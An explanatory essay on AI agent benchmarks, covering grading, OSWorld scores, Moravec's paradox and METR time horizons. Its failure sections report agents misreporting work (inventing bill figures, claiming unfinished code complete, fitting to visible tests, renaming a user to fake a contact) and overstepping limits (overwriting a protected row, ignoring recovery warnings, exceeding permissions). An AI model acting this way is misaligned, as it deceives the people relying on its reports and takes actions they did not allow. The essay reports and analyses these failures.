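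Wang and colleagues note that software is a tool for other kinds of work. An agent that can program may be able to reconcile accounts or reformat a thousand documents by writing a script. The agents in TheMCPCompany, for example, edited office files with Python. Some of the skill that coding benchmarks measure is therefore useful in an office, but these benchmarks can't show whether an agent would know which accounts to reconcile, or whom to ask when two of them don't match.

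## Why do benchmarks gather where grading is easy?

Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration on software to "methodological convenience". They think researchers favour fields where they can state a task briefly and check the result automatically. They inferred this from the pattern of tasks and did not ask benchmark builders, but builders' descriptions of their own methods mostly support it.

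### Ready-made tests and public code

A software project on GitHub already contains the bug report, the code from before the fix and the developers' tests, which is nearly everything a benchmark needs. SWE-bench could therefore collect its tasks by filtering existing material, whereas TheAgentCompany's tasks took an average of about 17 hours each to create.

Office work produces fewer ready-made tests. An accountant who completes a tax form doesn't also write a program to check other people's attempts. Researchers can add one later. Once someone has written the correct answers for the tax form in TheAgentCompany, checking an attempt is about as easy as checking code. But the researchers have to pay for that work, whereas software developers already write tests to keep their programs running.

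Benchmark builders also tend to choose work they know. Xu and colleagues note that some earlier teams picked tasks by reviewing records of their own computer use, which favoured the concerns of academic computer scientists. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this by selecting occupations by employment and pay, and their list included operations managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers. They dropped nursing because it is physical and set the rest in a software company.

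### Private files and expensive judges

Companies rarely publish their accounts, contracts or personnel files. Xu and colleagues filled their imaginary firm's websites with data from real software projects, and team members with experience in the relevant jobs prepared other material by hand.

Researchers need the owner's permission to use real company material. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from working businesses and built a benchmark of ten tasks. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from proprietary records of real workplace sessions. Private code is as hard to obtain as private accounts, but software researchers can use a huge supply of public code instead, while accounting researchers have very little public material.

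Expert judges also cost money. METR (2026) recruited four software maintainers by cold email to judge whether they would accept repairs written by AI. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. Their reviews covered 3 of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and 95 of its 500 tasks. To save time, METR asked them to review only half of the human-written repairs it used for comparison. Testing another model this way would take another round of reviews, whereas anyone can rerun automatic tests.

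### Selection inside broader benchmarks

Benchmarks that go beyond programming still leave out work that is hard to grade. Xu and colleagues write that they "mostly focused on concrete tasks that have well-defined goals and success criteria". Arranging a meeting when two people are free fits that description, but deciding which product the firm should build next does not, at least not until years later.

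*AutoBuddy* (2026) is a newer office simulation in which a program generates the company's staff, their access rights and a series of events, then computes the correct outcome of each event from a rule. In one example, three experiments finish, and a laboratory rule lets staff compare experiments only if they used the same data. The agent sees the evidence and a colleague's request, but not the answer. Computing the answers from rules makes grading straightforward, but only for situations that a written rule can settle.

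*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) applies automatic grading to 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Programs check whether the agent achieved the required results, met the time limits and avoided forbidden actions. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days. The benchmark shows that automatic grading can work for tasks far removed from coding if the builders turn a firm's rules into checks. Some qualities are still hard to grade automatically. A program can confirm that an agent told a customer about a delay before noon, but it can't easily tell whether the message was tactful enough to keep the customer.

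Coding benchmarks that add simulated people may still keep the original grading. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SWE-Interact, in which a fussy simulated expert introduces new requirements during the work. The analysis covers forgotten requirements and repeated work, but the original tests still decide whether the agent succeeded. Human judges allow a wider choice of tasks, but they too need a finished product to examine, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

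### From grading to training

Developers can use the same graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the higher-scoring attempts. People could score the attempts, but far more slowly than a program.

The attempts must also differ in score, or the training program has nothing to compare. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and only complete success counts. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the eight attempts have a 57% chance of including both a success and a failure. If it succeeds 1% of the time, that chance is less than 8%, and the model learns nothing from most sets of attempts. Partial credit helps with such hard tasks, and a program can award it by counting the checks an attempt passes.

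The AI researcher Jason Wei makes this the basis of a general rule. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. Verification is easiest when a task has five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
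- The result of the check closely follows the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions as better or worse.

Wei's evidence is that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties and that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Wei also says that benchmarks without those properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the solved benchmarks are a selected group, and we can't tell from their history how AI would have progressed on work that is hard to check. Wei also doesn't measure either of the two things the law claims are proportional. The underlying mechanism is still sound, because a model can learn more from more accurate scores.

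METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applies a similar argument to benchmarks. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for models than real work in the same field, because the tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and so easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. METR also finds it plausible that researchers choose fields where they expect progress soon. In that case, a survey of benchmarks would make AI progress look faster than it is across work as a whole.

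AI companies regularly cite SWE-bench results to advertise their models, according to The Decoder, which gives them a reason to train for similar tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Training on easily graded tasks could explain this rise, but so could general improvements in the models or exposure to the published solutions.

Comparing easy-to-grade tasks with hard-to-grade ones gives more direct evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models for METR on both kinds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving at coding but did worse on work that needed judgement. When models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of them useful.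 Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Wei's rule, though work that needs judgement may be hard for models for reasons other than being hard to grade.

### Benchmark attention or training data?

Xu and colleagues give two explanations for agents scoring higher on software tasks than on office tasks: developers focus on coding benchmarks, and public code is abundant. To test which matters more, researchers could train some copies of a model on additional office documents, give others graded office tasks to practise on, and give a third group both. If practice alone raised office scores to the level of software scores, a shortage of documents could not have been the main obstacle. If practice helped only the copies also trained on the documents, the data would matter more. Law offers a rougher check, since courts publish a great deal of text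 but agent benchmarks contain few legal tasks. Strong results on legal tasks would favour the data explanation, and weak results would favour the attention explanation.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran part of such an experiment at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, and reported it in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 simulated office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. For each task, a Python program checked the final state of the files and services. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

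| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 similar office tasks, kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4, choosing and calling functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |

On the office tasks kept out of training, the model's successes rose from 4 to 11. A few hundred graded tasks made a visible difference without a large store of private company documents, which favours the explanation from attention. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of new data, because before the reinforcement learning the model was trained to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts at office work by another model, Kimi K2.6. The trained model still failed nearly three quarters of the office tasks.

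The improvement in software is more surprising. The trained model solved 77 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the original had failed and, judging by the overall scores, failed about 35 that the original had solved. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between these two versions, but Ritchie and colleagues trained only one model, once, and a second run might turn out differently. The trained model ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, compared with 37.5% for the original, and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. It seems to have learned to check its work, which is as useful in an office as in programming. The experiment had no comparison model that practised on the same amount of software work, so it doesn't show how much that practice would have helped.

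### Passing most tests without finishing the job

A standard coding benchmark gives the agent a written description of the problem, but programmers in a company often have to find out what the problem is. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in its 101 assignments, each based on a different real software project. The agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who differ in their responsibilities, knowledge and willingness to help.

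According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the agent starts with a handover note that averages a little over 200 words. The remaining requirements are spread across documents, old chats and an average of six colleagues. The agent has to ask for them, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a note about what it did. Hidden tests then check the result.

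The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the work is done. But they completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments, respectively.

Much of this difference arises because an agent must meet every requirement to finish an assignment. Suppose an assignment has six requirements and the agent has a 63% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the assignment is then 0.63⁶, or about 6%. The same agent can therefore look strong or weak depending on whether a benchmark reports the share of tests passed or the share of assignments finished. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, mentions a similar gap in a test by the payments company Stripe, where the average score was 78.1% but only 29.4% of attempts passed every required check.

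The arithmetic is only part of the explanation. When Xuan and colleagues supplied all the requirements at the start, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving. With six independent requirements, an increase from 63% to 79% would raise the completion rate to about 24%, but the completion rate did not rise at all. So the failures must be unevenly spread, perhaps because most assignments contain at least one requirement that these models can't meet even when it is stated at the start.

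The agents also lost track of the work at several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often didn't ask again. Of the requirements agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests. Similarly, in *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents that had to build other agents often fitted their programs to the visible example cases, did poorly on hidden cases, and claimed to have completed work that their own records showed was unfinished.

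SWE-CoWork's completion rates are low because it uses different tasks and requires complete work. Programs still graded it, so builders of coding benchmarks could include more of this kind of work without giving up automatic tests.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Tests miss some faults. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to use.

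Only four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not work properly despite passing. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a typical task. Four solutions are too few to estimate a rate, and the projects have unusually high standards, but the faults show what the tests did not cover.

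In METR's larger study in 2026, the maintainers themselves reviewed 296 repairs by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these repairs, 265 had passed the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that pass. The maintainers rejected some repairs for poor style, but others because they damaged other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported bug.

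METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model whose repairs they accepted 34% of the time would score 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the test scores.

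This is good evidence that a test score overstates how much of an agent's code a project could use without changes. It is weaker evidence about what agents can do, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises the code after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

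### The case for grading by program

The same tests should give the same result for the same code, whoever runs them, so researchers can compare models released years apart and outsiders can check the grading. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because anyone can inspect the test files. It traced many of the faults to developers having written the tests to check one particular change, so some tests reject other correct solutions or accept incomplete ones.

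Human judgement is much less stable. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the repairs that their own projects had adopted. With only 47 repairs, the underlying acceptance rate could reasonably lie between 54% and 80%. The model in METR's example would then score between 43% and 63% instead of exactly 50%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, software engineers marked 249 of the 731 tasks as broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200. When the agents reported a fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers saw as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. An AI judge can also distort training, because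 a model may learn to write what the judge scores highly instead of what a user needs.

A stable but imperfect test is most useful for comparing models, provided its errors affect them all to a similar degree. METR's reviews give some reason to doubt that they do. The maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models, and a score based only on passing tests does not show this difference.

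## Why do agents fail at work that people find simple?

Agents may have had less practice at office work than at software. To find out what goes wrong when they attempt office work, researchers read the step-by-step records of failed attempts. Xu and colleagues did this for TheAgentCompany and described several failures that surprised them because people rarely make such mistakes. They did not count how often each one occurred.

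### Seeing and operating a screen

Most people close a pop-up window almost without noticing. In TheAgentCompany, the office-file site ownCloud shows a welcome pop-up with an "x" for closing it. The OpenHands agent, which reads web pages as text, got stuck on many tasks because it failed to click the "x". OWL RolePlay, a scaffold that shows the model pictures of the page, had less trouble with the pop-up, but it clicked the wrong things more often and got lost more easily in complicated pages. The pop-up failure therefore came at least partly from the scaffold.

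*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of skill with 369 tasks on a real desktop, using ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The median task took a person just under two minutes. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks. The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24% with the help of a text list giving the position of each button. No model completed more than 5.8% with only a picture of the screen.

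A model that works from a screenshot has to give a button's position as two numbers, such as 300 pixels across and 540 down. When Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts, they found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The model often described the right steps in its notes and then missed the button. A stray click could open another program, and the agent often couldn't recover. Moving or shrinking the window, or cluttering the screen with other programs, also cut an agent's success by about 60% to 80% on 28 tasks it had done fairly well.

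The students scored between 70.5% and 75% on every type of task. The agents' scores varied far more. GPT-4o, given both the picture and the text list, completed 41.7% of the operating-system tasks, which often need only typed commands, and 6.2% of the office tasks.

Scores have risen greatly since then. The table combines results from Xie and colleagues, R&D World, the technology site GReverse, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the OSWorld team's records.

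| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, OSWorld team's records | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, best system listed | 90.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the students in February 2026. DevStyler reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed them with 75.0%, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. Better models explain only part of the rise. The 2026 scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, and Claude Fable 5 could take up to 100 steps, compared with 15 for the agents of 2024. The students also set a modest standard, since a daily spreadsheet user would probably do better than a student who had never opened the program.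 Even so, a system that completes 86% of these tasks can't be missing buttons very often.

Longer tasks are still much harder for agents. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed only 20.6% of them. According to the researchers, agents mostly failed because they lost track of instructions, missed new information or didn't check their work, and rarely because they couldn't operate the interface.

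One remaining weakness in how agents use the screen is clicking on moving targets. On a simulated travel site, an advertisement keeps moving while the agent tries to make a booking. The agent receives a still picture, correctly identifies the close button and clicks where the button was a few seconds earlier. A person follows the button with their eyes. More frequent pictures and quicker responses would help, so this is partly a limit of the scaffold.

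Newer models score higher on OSWorld 2.0, but developers usually quote scores that include partial credit. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* gives 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's score is not directly comparable with the students' 72% on the original OSWorld, because the students' figure counts only correctly completed tasks and those tasks were much shorter. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% for completed tasks. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

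### Writing code instead of using the screen

Agents often work without using the screen at all. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang and colleagues recorded the actions and screens of professionals and agents. A language model then grouped the recorded actions into steps, each with a purpose such as cleaning a table or making a chart. People and agents followed much the same procedure, with 83.0% of their steps matching, nearly always in the same order.

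People moved between spreadsheets, presentation software and design software, while agents wrote programs for almost everything, with a program-use rate of 93.8%. Agents did this even for slides and graphic design, and even when their developers had trained them to use a mouse and keyboard.

Code is often the better method. A program can clean 10,000 rows of data faster than a person and with fewer mistakes. On tasks that both agents and professionals completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The professionals charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39.

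Writing code works less well when the result has to look right, because an agent can write a slide or web page without ever viewing it. When asked to design a company's web page, two of the three professionals made one that suited phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents' pages suited only laptops.

Some models from 2026 still tend to work through code instead of the screen. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, direct commands and files, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 divided its activity evenly between these methods and the screen. When asked to add approved purchases to a workbook, GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the file and overwrote a protected row. But it scored zero on only 19% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 4.7, so working through code was not a disadvantage overall.

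### Context that nobody wrote down

An employee who files an expense claim remembers the trip, knows their staff details and has probably heard which of two policies is current. An agent has only the request and whatever it can find. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, it has to read the company's guide, match receipts in an email account with charges on a bank statement, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence, but by the time it submitted the claim it had lost track of the exact daily allowances and attachments.

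The purchasing task described above also tests whether the agent can tell which rule applies. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message replaces an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook's format intact but missed a colleague's approval. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents treat such messages as background noise instead of revising the plan.

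If the missing fact is in an old report that the agent could open, failing to look for it is a weakness in the agent. But a new employee would also lack a fact that exists only in a colleague's memory, so comparing an agent with someone who has worked at the firm for years mixes differences in ability with differences in information. A fairer comparison would use capable people on their first day, with the same files and the same chance to ask questions.

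Supplying the missing information doesn't always solve the problem. In SWE-CoWork, it did not raise the share of assignments that agents finished.

### Following up with colleagues

In one TheAgentCompany task, an agent asked a simulated colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi from the frontend team. The agent then treated the task as finished without contacting Chen Xinyi. A person would understand without being told that the point of asking was to meet someone.

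Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of social skills. The agent may instead have stopped too early, which agents also do on tasks that involve no coworkers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the same recommendation in a written checklist. If the agent still stopped, a lack of social skills would not explain the failure.

Agents also fail to ask the user for information when they should. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an application for a DS-2019, a form for exchange visitors to the United States, is missing some financial evidence. Weaker agents could have asked the user for the evidence but submitted the incomplete application. On the benchmark's six tasks that test this skill, Claude Opus 4.7 earned an average of 52.0% of the credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%, but six tasks are too few to rank the models.

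By late 2026 the main weakness seems to be a lack of persistence, since the agents in SWE-CoWork often gave up on a question when a colleague put off answering it.

### Scanned pages and spreadsheets

A person can look at a photograph of a bill and pick out the total. In Wang and colleagues' study of human and agent workers, the agent that invented figures for such bills must have been able to read them too, but it lacked a good procedure. It completed the task correctly once the researchers gave it an outline of how people had done the job: open the bills one at a time, copy the figures from each, and combine them in a spreadsheet at the end.

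Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports in PDFs the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. Because the reports were public, this may have done no harm. A firm's private accounts would have no other copy online, and an agent that took figures from a similar document would give a wrong answer that looked plausible.

Advice did not always help. On a data-analysis task, an agent could not find the right files in a set of folders, even with an outline of the human procedure. Once a person had collected the files, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

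Documents are still difficult for the models of 2026. Agentpedia lists Claude Fable 5 at 29.8% on GDP.pdf, which uses dense professional PDFs, and 57.9% on OfficeQA Pro, which uses US Treasury bulletins. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 22.5% and 48.1%. Without human scores, these results don't show that the models fail at something people find simple, because such documents may also be hard for people to read.

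Spreadsheet chores are not always easy for people either. Xie and colleagues found that agents were inefficient at copying, pasting and editing cells in bulk, and that people often made careless errors on the same tasks.

### Reporting work that is not finished

Another agent in TheAgentCompany had to question a particular person on the chat program but couldn't find that person, so it changed another user's name to the one it was looking for. The renamed user would still not have known the answers. An employee in the same position would normally report that the person was missing.

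The invented bill figures are a similar failure, since the agent delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning that it couldn't extract the data. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may reinforce this behaviour when it rewards agents for producing a final product without checking the steps or the quality. They did not test this, but a grader that can't tell invented figures from real ones would reward both equally.

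Shortcuts were still common in mid-2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. Some of these shortcuts may be harmless, but others carry risks, such as when one agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Less than 7% of the agents' activity went to recovering from and repairing mistakes.

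The newest models may be better at respecting limits. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That result is relevant to the case of the renamed user, but less relevant to false reports of success, which were still common in SWE-CoWork.

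### Moravec's paradox

The observation that machines fail at things people find easy is much older than language models. The best-known version is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

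Moravec explained this gap by evolution. The parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement encode a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People see and move so well that they don't notice how difficult it is, and they find reasoning hard because they have not yet mastered it. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and argued that it works only because older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. On this view, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

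Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* applies the paradox only to skills old enough for natural selection to have had time to optimise them. The paradox would not cover tasks that people find easy for other reasons, such as schooling or long practice.

### Objections to the paradox

Doubts about the pattern predate Moravec's book. Wikipedia's *Moravec's paradox* reports that in 1983 Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, said a myth had grown up in the field that reasoning is easy to automate and recognition is hard.

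The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the fullest case against Moravec's paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He mainly objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that people remember the examples that fit. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both. Such tasks are less interesting, so AI researchers talk much more about those that only people or only machines do well.

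This selection can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Across all 100, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for AI. Now suppose people discuss all 50 tasks in the last two groups, but only five from each of the first two. Of the 60 tasks they discuss, 30 are easy for people, and AI finds 25 of those hard. The other 30 are hard for people, and AI finds only five of those hard. The paradox then appears to be a strong rule, although it comes entirely from the choice of examples.

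Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning about the real world requires common sense, which even supporters of the paradox say is hard for machines, so reasoning may not be a skill that computers can acquire separately. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until a breakthrough in about 2012, and the main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec was writing.

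Another of Narayanan's arguments, that AI was still far from replacing human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, now looks weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports two solved problems in the physics of black holes. Success in mathematics fits Narayanan's view that machines reason best in closed fields, because mathematics has exact rules, but physics is harder to describe as closed.

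OSWorld 2.0 comes closer to the test Narayanan asks for because it rates every task's difficulty for both people and agents. It counts a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the credit. By that standard, 44.4% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those that take half an hour to two hours and 76.3% of the longer ones. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for agents too, but we would expect the opposite if the paradox applied to all work.

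The short tasks offer it some support, since only 11.1% of them were easy for agents. But the published percentages are consistent with only nine short tasks, one of which was easy. The researchers also built the benchmark around difficulties they considered common in real work and neglected by earlier tests, such as screens that change while the agent is thinking, so its tasks are not a neutral sample.

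### Which failures the paradox explains

Inaccurate clicking fits the paradox best. Finding a button and guiding a hand to it depends on eyesight and coordination, which evolved long ago. The agents of 2024 often planned the right steps but missed the button. The paradox does not predict how long such a weakness will last, and on short tasks this one had largely gone within about two years. The ownCloud pop-up is a weaker example, because the agent that got stuck there was reading the page as text.

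Reading bills only partly fits Moravec's explanation. Recognising shapes is an ancient skill, but writing is only a few thousand years old, and the agent succeeded once it had a better procedure. Moravec's passage is about perception and movement. Dealing with colleagues could also count as an old skill, since people's ancestors lived in groups, but extending the passage to each new thing that agents do badly means choosing examples to fit the explanation.

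The paradox doesn't explain the other failures. An agent that doesn't know which policy is current may just lack the information, and a firm could prevent some of those mistakes by keeping its current rules in one place. Renaming a user and inventing figures are more likely to come from training that rewards a finished product without checking how the agent made it.

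## Does the time a task takes a person predict whether an agent can do it?

Researchers can measure how long a task takes a person more objectively than how hard it feels, and METR uses this time to chart AI progress. On METR's software tasks, agents fail more often the longer the task takes a person. In a much larger study of written tasks from 22 of O\*NET's 23 job families, the time a person needed made little difference.

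### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have an average of about five years' relevant experience, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.

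The agent makes six attempts at each task, which a program grades. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's success to human time:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's human time and h is the agent's time horizon. The left side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When t equals h, both sides are zero, which means the agent succeeds half the time. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. It averaged about 0.6 in METR's original study.

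With that slope, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents usually complete tasks several times faster than people do, when they succeed. METR's human times are for people new to the project.

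A task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. By this rule, a clerk who spends six hours entering 300 unrelated receipts is repeating a task of just over a minute. Many office chores are long only because they repeat a short task, so an agent's time horizon is weak evidence of how reliably it would finish them.

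### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, the steps are independent, and it can't fix mistakes. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 200 steps it is 13%, and for 300 steps 5%. An agent that entered 99% of receipts correctly would therefore rarely finish a batch of 300 without a mistake, even though each receipt is easy.

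In METR's results, the success rate falls less steeply than this as tasks get longer. If errors accumulated this simply, an agent that completed 60% of tasks of a given length would complete 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of tasks ten times as long. With METR's typical slope, it would complete about 17%. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, and tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a given agent.

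GPT-5's results show how large those differences are. Its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore seem to come from particular things it can't do rather than from random slips. For someone deciding whether to give an agent a two-hour task, the 50% figure mostly reflects uncertainty about whether the task is one the agent can reliably do or one it will usually fail.

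### The horizon in late 2026

Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour.

METR's older tasks could not have supported such a high figure. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. In May, it still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes the times people take to complete them as estimates.

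The pace of improvement is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or too low by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time would hardly change, because the error would affect old and new models alike. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could change too, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

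Human time still predicts failure well across METR's tasks as a whole. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, and compared these estimates with the human times. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but among tasks of about two to 30 minutes, human time and difficulty for AI were almost unrelated. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

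The flat stretch mainly affects the horizons of models from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems in the data, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match the standard one. But they warn that there could be another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, among tasks longer than those they studied. They note that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

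Real work may be harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-based horizons from another index of AI ability instead of using METR's direct measurements, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. The direction of the gap is less doubtful, because METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

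### The same length in other fields

In July 2025, METR compared horizons across nine existing benchmarks. On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test agents on desktop programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

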